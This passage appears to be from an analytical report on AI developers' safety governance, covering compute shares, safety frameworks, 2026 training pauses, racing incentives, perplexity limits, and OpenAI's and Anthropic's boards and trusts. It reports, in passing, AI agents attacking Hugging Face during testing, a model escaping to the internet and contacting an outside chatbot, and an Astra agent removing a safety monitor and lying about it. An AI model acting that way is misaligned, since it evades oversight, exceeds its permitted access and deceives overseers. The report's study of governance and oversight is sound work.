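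### What staff and compute figures can show

Developers' figures for the share of computing power they devote to safety are not directly comparable because they measure different things. OpenAI promised to devote to safety 20 per cent of all the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Anthropic's figure for safety, roughly 6 per cent, is a share of its research computing alone, measured over one sample week in July 2026. If research took half of Anthropic's total computing power, for example, safety research would account for 3 per cent of the total.

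Anthropic also decided for itself which work to count as safety. Without comparable figures from Google DeepMind and Meta, nobody can tell whether 6 per cent is high or low for the industry.

Reporting lines are also hard to compare. At OpenAI, the head of safety reports to an executive who also leads research. At Google DeepMind, the chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. Both arrangements give safety staff a direct route to a powerful executive who also has a reason to want launches to go ahead.

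Counting safety staff becomes less useful as developers merge their teams. If a safety researcher joins a group that trains models and spends half her time on safety, a headcount will include her as one safety researcher or leave her out. Kokotajlo could estimate that a group of 30 had shrunk to 16 because it was still recognisable as a group. After a merger, the company may be doing more safety work, but outsiders will find that harder to check.

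A developer could publish more useful figures, such as how much compute its safety researchers requested, how much they received, and how often it refused a request because capability researchers wanted the same machines. In 2023 OpenAI announced how much compute it would give a safety team, but Leike and anonymous staff, rather than the company, revealed that the team was struggling to get it.

### Does a merger integrate safety or remove a dissenting voice?

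Safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model can influence it while it is still easy to change. They also learn things that nobody writes down, such as which test results colleagues privately distrust. The three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, show how valuable this can be. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to follow, and all three were worrying about less readable designs before the public had heard of those designs. Outside evaluators would have had trouble doing either without the company's help.

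Glaese's promotion could strengthen safety for the same reason. She had been head of alignment, so OpenAI put someone with safety research experience in a senior research post. The people who train models may take an argument from her more seriously than the same argument from a separate department.

The disadvantage is that everyone in this arrangement depends on the company, and ultimately on the same managers. They can lose their jobs, their access to the models and any shares they haven't yet earned. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. His knowledge was most useful inside the company, and he lost most of his influence when he left.

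The merger also recreates the multitask problem at a more senior level. The safety researchers under Jain can still specialise, but Glaese has to balance research and safety herself. If the company judges her mainly by how good its models are, she will settle conflicts between the two without anyone else seeing how.

The Hugging Face investigation is an example of these competing duties. According to OpenAI, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited investigation. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, and another executive might have made the same decision. But if separate people had led research and safety, the disagreement would have been between two people of similar rank instead of between a researcher and his vice-president.

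SUBSAFE suggests that safety staff can avoid this without leaving the organisation, provided that managers with a deadline can't overrule them. An AI developer could place its safety researchers in the training teams and have a separate executive set their pay and hear their objections.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a merger has worked, because success and failure can look alike at first. Suppose that before a merger, safety staff formally object to 20 features of each new model, and after it they object to only eight. They may be fixing problems earlier, over lunch with the engineers, or they may have given up. Later evidence could help to separate the two:

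| Evidence | If safety is better integrated | If dissent has weakened |
|---|---|---|
| When staff raise problems | Earlier in training | Less often at every stage |
| Serious problems that outsiders find after release | Fewer | As many or more |
| Disputes over compute | Safety sometimes wins | Capability nearly always wins |
| Written objections above the vice-president | Continue when staff disagree | Become rare, even over risky launches |

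The second row is probably the most useful because the company has the least control over it. If outsiders used to find five serious problems in each new model and now find two, the merger has probably helped. If they now find 15, safety staff either missed the problems or kept quiet. The comparison could still mislead, since newer models are more capable and outsiders may be looking harder than before.

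One early result favours the merger. In September 2026, two months after Chen's memo, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, so the new structure did not prevent the company from acting on them. But politicians and the press were still asking about Hugging Face at the time. Schlanger thought offices like these need such outside pressure, and a merged safety team may find it harder to delay a launch when fewer people are watching.

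## What AI developers do when a safety promise becomes costly

A developer can keep some outside pressure on itself by publishing its promises, because anyone can later compare them with what it did. Safety frameworks are promises of this kind, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### How a framework should bind its author

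Under most frameworks, the developer sets a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then tests whether its models reach the threshold. A model that does needs a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, or tighter security against theft of the weights. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer halts the release or, in stricter frameworks, the training.

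Halting a model's release or development is usually the most expensive step, and fewer companies promise it than promise safeguards. METR found safeguards for released models in all twelve safety frameworks, but conditions for halting a release in only nine and for halting development in eight.

Managers can use their own judgement at every step. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical or biological weapons, and somebody has to decide how much help is significant. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. If it has, somebody must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders can reject the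 advice of its Safety Advisory Group.

Managers can use this freedom to be cautious, as OpenAI has done by treating models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But the executives in the release example could also finish the three-week test, dislike the result, and find defensible reasons to decide that the model is just below the threshold.

A company can also rewrite its safety framework. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. It also doubled one of the intervals between full assessments, from three months' worth of accumulated improvements to six. Another change made the framework stricter by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

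### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and in 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise made safety an absolute condition because it didn't depend on what rivals did. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still included it.

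Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

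Anthropic kept some promises to delay its most capable models. For now, these are models that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
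| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No specific promise to delay |

In the release example, the rival is two weeks away, so Anthropic has no significant lead. It could launch without breaking its policy unless it had strong evidence that all its competitors were careful.

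Anthropic replaced its pause commitment mostly with disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on its models. In the report, it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted version. Anthropic also promises not to weaken its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, whatever its rivals do.

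Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant and whether its competitors' safeguards are strong, and it gains commercially from answers that let it continue. A single careless competitor also cancels its promise to match careful ones.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. In its defence, a promise that a company expects to break protects nobody, and it may be better for people to learn in advance that it won't be kept. But under the new policy, Anthropic will sacrifice roughly its lead for safety and no more, so safety is now a major consideration to be weighed against others.

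Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks in force. It last revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

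| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Models covered | Includes models used only inside OpenAI | Mainly released models, with some internal uses |
| Release | No release at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
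| Development | Safeguards required during development at the "Critical" level | OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable; no explicit rule for stopping |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves descriptions of the threats and recommends safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform the decision to accept a risk |
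| Rivals with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements | No provision |
| Review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework "watered-down" and argues that the company has walked back its commitments. This is partly unfair, because the newer framework covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the older Preparedness Framework in 2025, although OpenAI calls its approach to the subject exploratory. In its announcement of the newer framework, OpenAI also says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

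The campaigners have a stronger point about penalties. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, the document with the weaker rules on development and outside testing. Making a framework enforceable may lead a company to promise less in it, because a broken promise can then bring a fine.

OpenAI's provision about rivals resembles Anthropic's argument about acting alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. How strict that condition is depends on what OpenAI compares. Suppose a rival's model already lets 100 criminals a year attempt a serious cyberattack. OpenAI could argue that its own model adds no risk if the same 100 people would use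 it instead. That argument would be wrong if easier access led another 20 people to attempt an attack, and nobody could count them before the release.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and didn't use its rivals as a reason to relax its safety precautions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

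On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks, which gave it a second reason for caution. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It also moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, so capability work waited longer.

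On 20 September another model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring model caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. When it resumed on 1 October, it kept the models offline.

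| Restraint | Trigger | How long | Cost | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Hugging Face attack, then the warning about Astra | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI's second pause | A model reached the internet | 11 days | A "competitive cost", with no figure | OpenAI's own account |
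| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety evaluations | From September; OpenAI still cited it in November | Revenue from a finished model, with no figure | Anyone can see that the model isn't on sale, but not why |
| Anthropic holding back Mythos | Danger of cyberattacks | February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Anyone can see the release date, but not the length of the lead |
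| OpenAI's reviews before each stage | Hugging Face attack | Permanent | Slower releases | METR will assess the largest training run |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use to run. Monitoring requires this extra computing power for every test, whereas a pause is temporary, so cutting back on monitoring will be tempting after a few years without incidents.

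These delays are evidence that safety can win a conflict at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that a framework can make it win. Accidents prompted both training pauses. The framework's threshold did lead to the extra restrictions on Astra, but the framework didn't yet specify the safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level, but designated Astra as Critical on 1 September without having done so. *Not For Private Gain* complains that OpenAI had to improvise the safeguards "at the moment of need".

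OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause for 11 days, and a company that cared only about its profits might have done the same. Another escape could have led to new investigations and lost customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

Astra also shows that passing a safety test does not guarantee safe behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, while Astra never tried. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet and released it. In October, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the company disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some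 code and lied about it.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the resulting slower releases as worthwhile. The rule resembles the Navy's certification of submarines, but OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" review the decisions. OpenAI also wants *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that the company will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

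### Why waiting alone can look irrational

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment is an example of a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose that developers A and B can each finish their safety tests or launch early. If they launch together, they split a $1,200 million market equally. If only one launches early, it takes $1,000 million and the other gets $200 million. Each untested launch also costs each company $150 million on average, because an accident with either model would frighten customers away from both.

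Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B waits | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 600, B 600 | A 50, B 850 |
| **A launches early** | A 850, B 50 | A 300, B 300 |

If B waits, A earns 850 by launching early and 600 by waiting. If B launches early, A earns 300 by launching early too and 50 by waiting. A therefore does better by launching early in either case, and so does B. They end up with 300 each, although each would have earned 600 if both had waited.

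The result depends on how much an accident costs the company that causes it. Launching early brings in an extra $400 million of business, whatever the other developer does, and costs the company $150 million. If the cost were $450 million, each developer would wait even if it expected the other to launch. OpenAI's pauses may have a similar explanation, since the Hugging Face attack showed that an accident could be very expensive for OpenAI. Competition therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for one company to hold back.

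Anthropic also claims that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. Suppose developers A and B each have half the market, and each one's model would do $500 million of harm to outsiders if released untested. If A waits to test its model and B doesn't, B's share rises to five-sixths, and the harm from its model rises in proportion to about $833 million. If A's tested model does no harm, total harm still falls from $1,000 million to $833 million. But if A's untested model would have done only $200 million of harm, waiting raises the total from $700 million to $833 million.

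In this example, waiting alone backfires only if A's untested model is less than two-thirds as dangerous as B's. A developer that relies on this argument must therefore believe that its model is much safer than its rival's before it has finished the work that would show this. This calculation leaves out the safety research that A might lose by falling behind, a loss that Anthropic stresses. It also leaves out the chance that B would follow A's example, which was the original hope behind Amodei's "race to the top".

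An agreement could make launching early less profitable by penalising it. If every early launch brought a $300 million penalty, both developers would do better to wait. If an inspector caught only half the early launches, the expected penalty would fall to $150 million and both would launch early again. A shared limit therefore needs reliable inspection as well as a signed agreement.

### Proposals to slow down together

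By the autumn of 2026 people at both companies were asking for such an agreement. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff had signed a petition about the pace of development. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". OpenAI asked for international standards that would help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

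On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way of measuring where a limit should be. He suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next *token*, or fragment of text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, OpenAI's figures translate as follows:

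| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 per cent |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47 per cent |
| Range where OpenAI expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 per cent |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He fears that AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve.

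One advantage of a limit on perplexity over the thresholds in safety frameworks is that it would apply even if a model had dangerous abilities its developer hadn't thought to test for. Pachocki expects important new abilities at the next range of scores, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

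A limit on perplexity would also leave a large gap, which Pachocki acknowledges. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity, so a developer could stop at the limit and still make its models more powerful this way. Developers would first have to agree on a common test, because they measure perplexity on different data and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code.

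Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out that Pachocki didn't specify where the first limit should be or when it should start. No other developer had publicly agreed to it. Without a number, nobody can tell how much OpenAI is offering to give up, because a limit of 0.60 would let it pass through the whole range in which it expects new abilities, while 0.75 would stop it almost at once.

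Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. They also wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which is close to what Balesni had proposed inside OpenAI before his dismissal.

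Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to check that developers are keeping to the limit, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that OpenAI's new embedded assessors have narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messages. A developer that paused at the limit would have to trust its rivals' published scores, as the Navy trusted the foundry's test cards.

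## Boards, trusts and legal duties above the management

Managers who publish a safety promise can usually change it later, as Anthropic did in February 2026, unless someone above them objects. In most companies that is the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, but the company reinstated him less than a week later.

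### Legal power and usable power

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, so the directors had no duty to make money for shareholders and needed nobody's permission to dismiss him. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman's return was then sought by Microsoft, the company's main investor, by venture capitalists, and by OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. He was chief executive again within five days. Stokel-Walker recounts that most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

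OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody had outvoted them. But a board's power in practice also depends on whether the people the company needs will go along with its decision. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion on paper, mostly because of its researchers and the computing power it got from Microsoft. If it had lost both, the directors would have had full control of a company with very little value left.

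An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. We therefore can't infer from the episode how staff would react to a delay on safety grounds. They would probably resist it less, because waiting three weeks for a launch would hurt them much less than losing a leader they want to keep. A board may find a narrow power to delay a model more useful than the much larger power to dismiss the chief executive.

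### What a public benefit corporation requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and OpenAI turned its business into one in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the form as allowing a board to pursue all three at once. The directors decide how much weight to give each interest.

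In the release example, a board that weighted harm and money equally would launch, and one that gave harm ten times the weight of money would wait, yet both could say they had balanced the interests.

The form therefore protects a cautious board more than it restrains a reckless one. If shareholders complain about a costly delay, the directors can answer that the law required them to consider other people too. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even when that hurts shareholders in the near term.

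OpenAI's charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Humanity can't go to court, so someone else has to enforce that duty. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". This gave the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, a say when OpenAI planned to remove the non-profit from oversight of its business. Anthropic has no non-profit above it, so nobody has the same role there.

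### OpenAI's agreement with California

Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, each spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's plans. OpenAI dropped the idea of removing the non-profit, which is now the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.

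The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 clauses. These four determine who can stop a model:

- *Clause 8* covers the company's directors. On safety and security issues they may consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not consider stockholders' money "or any other interest".
- *Clause 9* keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the Foundation, outside the company. A contract between the two must give the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security.
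- *Clause 10* bars the committee's chair from the company's board. He can still attend all its meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
- *Clause 11* lets the committee demand safeguards or halt a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

Clause 11 closes a gap in safety frameworks by letting the committee stop a release even when managers have found reasons to place the model just below a threshold.

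Clause 8 changes the calculation in the release example. There, a company waited if w × p × H was greater than C, the commercial cost of waiting. OpenAI's directors have to leave C out. But a delay can also harm the mission, for example by keeping a useful product from people or by helping a less careful rival. If D is that harm, the directors should wait when

p × H > D.

The weight w drops out because both sides now measure effects on people. The expected harm from skipping the test is still $20 million. If the delay would cost users $5 million in lost benefits, the directors must wait, even though waiting loses the company $100 million. But if they think the rival is careless and put D at $30 million, they can launch. Clause 8 is much stricter than a duty to balance interests, but directors who believe the world is safer with OpenAI ahead can still make the decision shareholders would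 prefer.

The clause also applies only to "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it thinks this covers. Skipping a test for dangerous capabilities clearly counts, but it is less clear whether giving safety researchers less computing power does, and managers might call that an ordinary budget decision and weigh the money as usual. The campaigners want OpenAI to publish the contract behind the committee's approval right and to disclose whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

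The agreement could also weaken over time. Clause 11 says the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but it also requires OpenAI to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to that authority. OpenAI doesn't need his consent, so it isn't clear that he could block a change. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the memorandum.

### How a release reaches the committee

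OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, according to OpenAI (2024), the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its members. It now acts in the last of three stages, after the Safety Advisory Group has made its recommendations and Altman or a designated alternative has decided on the release. The committee can accept that decision, ask for more information, require safeguards or halt the release.

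Suppose the advisory group in the release example recommends finishing the test, but Altman decides to launch without it. The committee can overrule him within the week if it knows the test is unfinished. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, might hear about it at a company board meeting, but only if someone raises it. The memorandum doesn't give safety staff a right to go to the committee directly. Clause 13 gives the Foundation access to the company's employees, so a committee member who suspected a problem could ask them.

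A power to halt releases also cannot prevent some harms that occur before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Clause 9 covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, which suggests that the committee could have insisted on a better sandbox.

### What the committee has done so far

Kolter testified about the committee's work in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's questions delayed a model while the company found the answers. He said nobody had pushed back.

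The committee has therefore used its authority, which many outsiders could not have known before the trial. But we don't know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether the company was already inclined to wait. It is also unclear why managers didn't resist. They may have accepted that the committee was in charge, or it may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. A long delay to an important launch, over Altman's objection, would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power.

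The committee may also be short of staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to support their oversight, although it had hired people to give out grants. The Foundation could probably fix this quickly, because clause 13 obliges the company to give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

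Nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap has some merit, since directors who sit on both boards know what the company is planning. But they also know its sales forecast, which they have to set aside when a safety question comes up. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

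In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY to both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that the two men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalties is annual training on directors' duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps give.

Separate directors wouldn't remove the conflict completely, because the Foundation is a large shareholder, with a stake worth close to $200 billion in September. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have almost $20 billion less for its charitable work. Clause 8 forbids the company's directors to consider this loss, but people planning to spend the money on curing diseases may find it hard to ignore.

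### Christiano's appointment and the missing report

OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also worked on AI for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

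Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He expects that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, which he thinks could increase capability very quickly. Developers also train agents to maximise reward, which might lead the agents to seek power or hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

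Christiano did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public-relations move, since OpenAI was facing an uproar over Hugging Face. That may explain the timing, but it matters less than what he can do in the job. He knows the technical subject well enough to notice a missing test, and he had published his doubts about the company before his first meeting. But he is still one member of a committee, and outsiders will learn that he disagrees with a decision only if he resigns or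 the committee publishes more than it has so far.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would have helped outsiders to judge. Clause 17 requires a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. The press doesn't seem to have covered it that autumn, although the company may have published it unnoticed.

In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses that never signed a memorandum. Whatever the court decides, the Foundation's directors now have a reason to ask more questions, because their own organisation is a defendant.

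OpenAI may also sell shares to the public, and it filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to AP (2026). The Foundation keeps control of the company as long as it holds its special stock, and only its own board can decide to give up that stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the committee's contract, would survive a listing.

### Who controls Anthropic

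Anthropic has already gone through a listing, and its prospectus shows in detail who can outvote whom. The company has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9 per cent of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | No |
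| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost nothing | Yes |

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. They choose four of the seven directors. The other three are elected by the general vote, which the founders control through Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct its entire 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

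The trust therefore has only a narrow majority on the board. If the three directors the founders elect vote together, they need only one of the trust's four directors to join them to win a vote. The trust can later replace that director, but the decision may already have taken effect.

Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several groups. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up part of their financial interest, and may be a sensible response to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when staff had valuable shares to protect.

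Earlier critics worried that Amazon and Google might be able to overrule the trust. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, but didn't say how large. Amazon and Google's stakes might have been big enough to form that majority. Their Class N shares now carry no general voting rights, so the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to insiders.

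The founders' special share will eventually expire as they leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all the elected directors in one year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point. If the trust's share ever passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions and so would keep the duty to balance.

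### Is the trust too weak?

The main argument against the trust is that its only power, replacing directors, is awkward to use. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei or hold back a model. If its members learned in week two of the release example that he intended to skip the test, they could call the directors to object. To stop him, they would have to replace some of the directors, and the new ones would then have to overrule him, all before the launch. OpenAI's committee could refuse to approve the release.

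Critics also doubt that the trustees would want to confront the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier, in his interview with Stokel-Walker, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. Anthropic has announced that another trustee is Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

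Anthropic's defenders could answer that the trust may influence decisions without ever replacing anyone, because directors know it can remove them. The trust may not need technical experts, since it can ask for advice. Bernanke has experience of making unpopular decisions at an institution designed to resist short-term pressure, and that experience may be harder to find than knowledge of machine learning.

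They could also say that the founders are the mission's best protection. The founders left OpenAI to start a company with a stronger emphasis on safety, and their 50.1 per cent stops investors from pushing them out for being too careful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity.

This is a good safeguard against investors taking over. It doesn't help if the founders want to launch too early, perhaps because they sincerely believe that safety depends on Anthropic staying at the frontier. The trustees would then have to resist the people who hold most of the general vote, run the company and have the loyalty of its staff. They would have legal power over the board, but they might find it as hard to use as OpenAI's directors found theirs.

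### What changes when the public can buy shares

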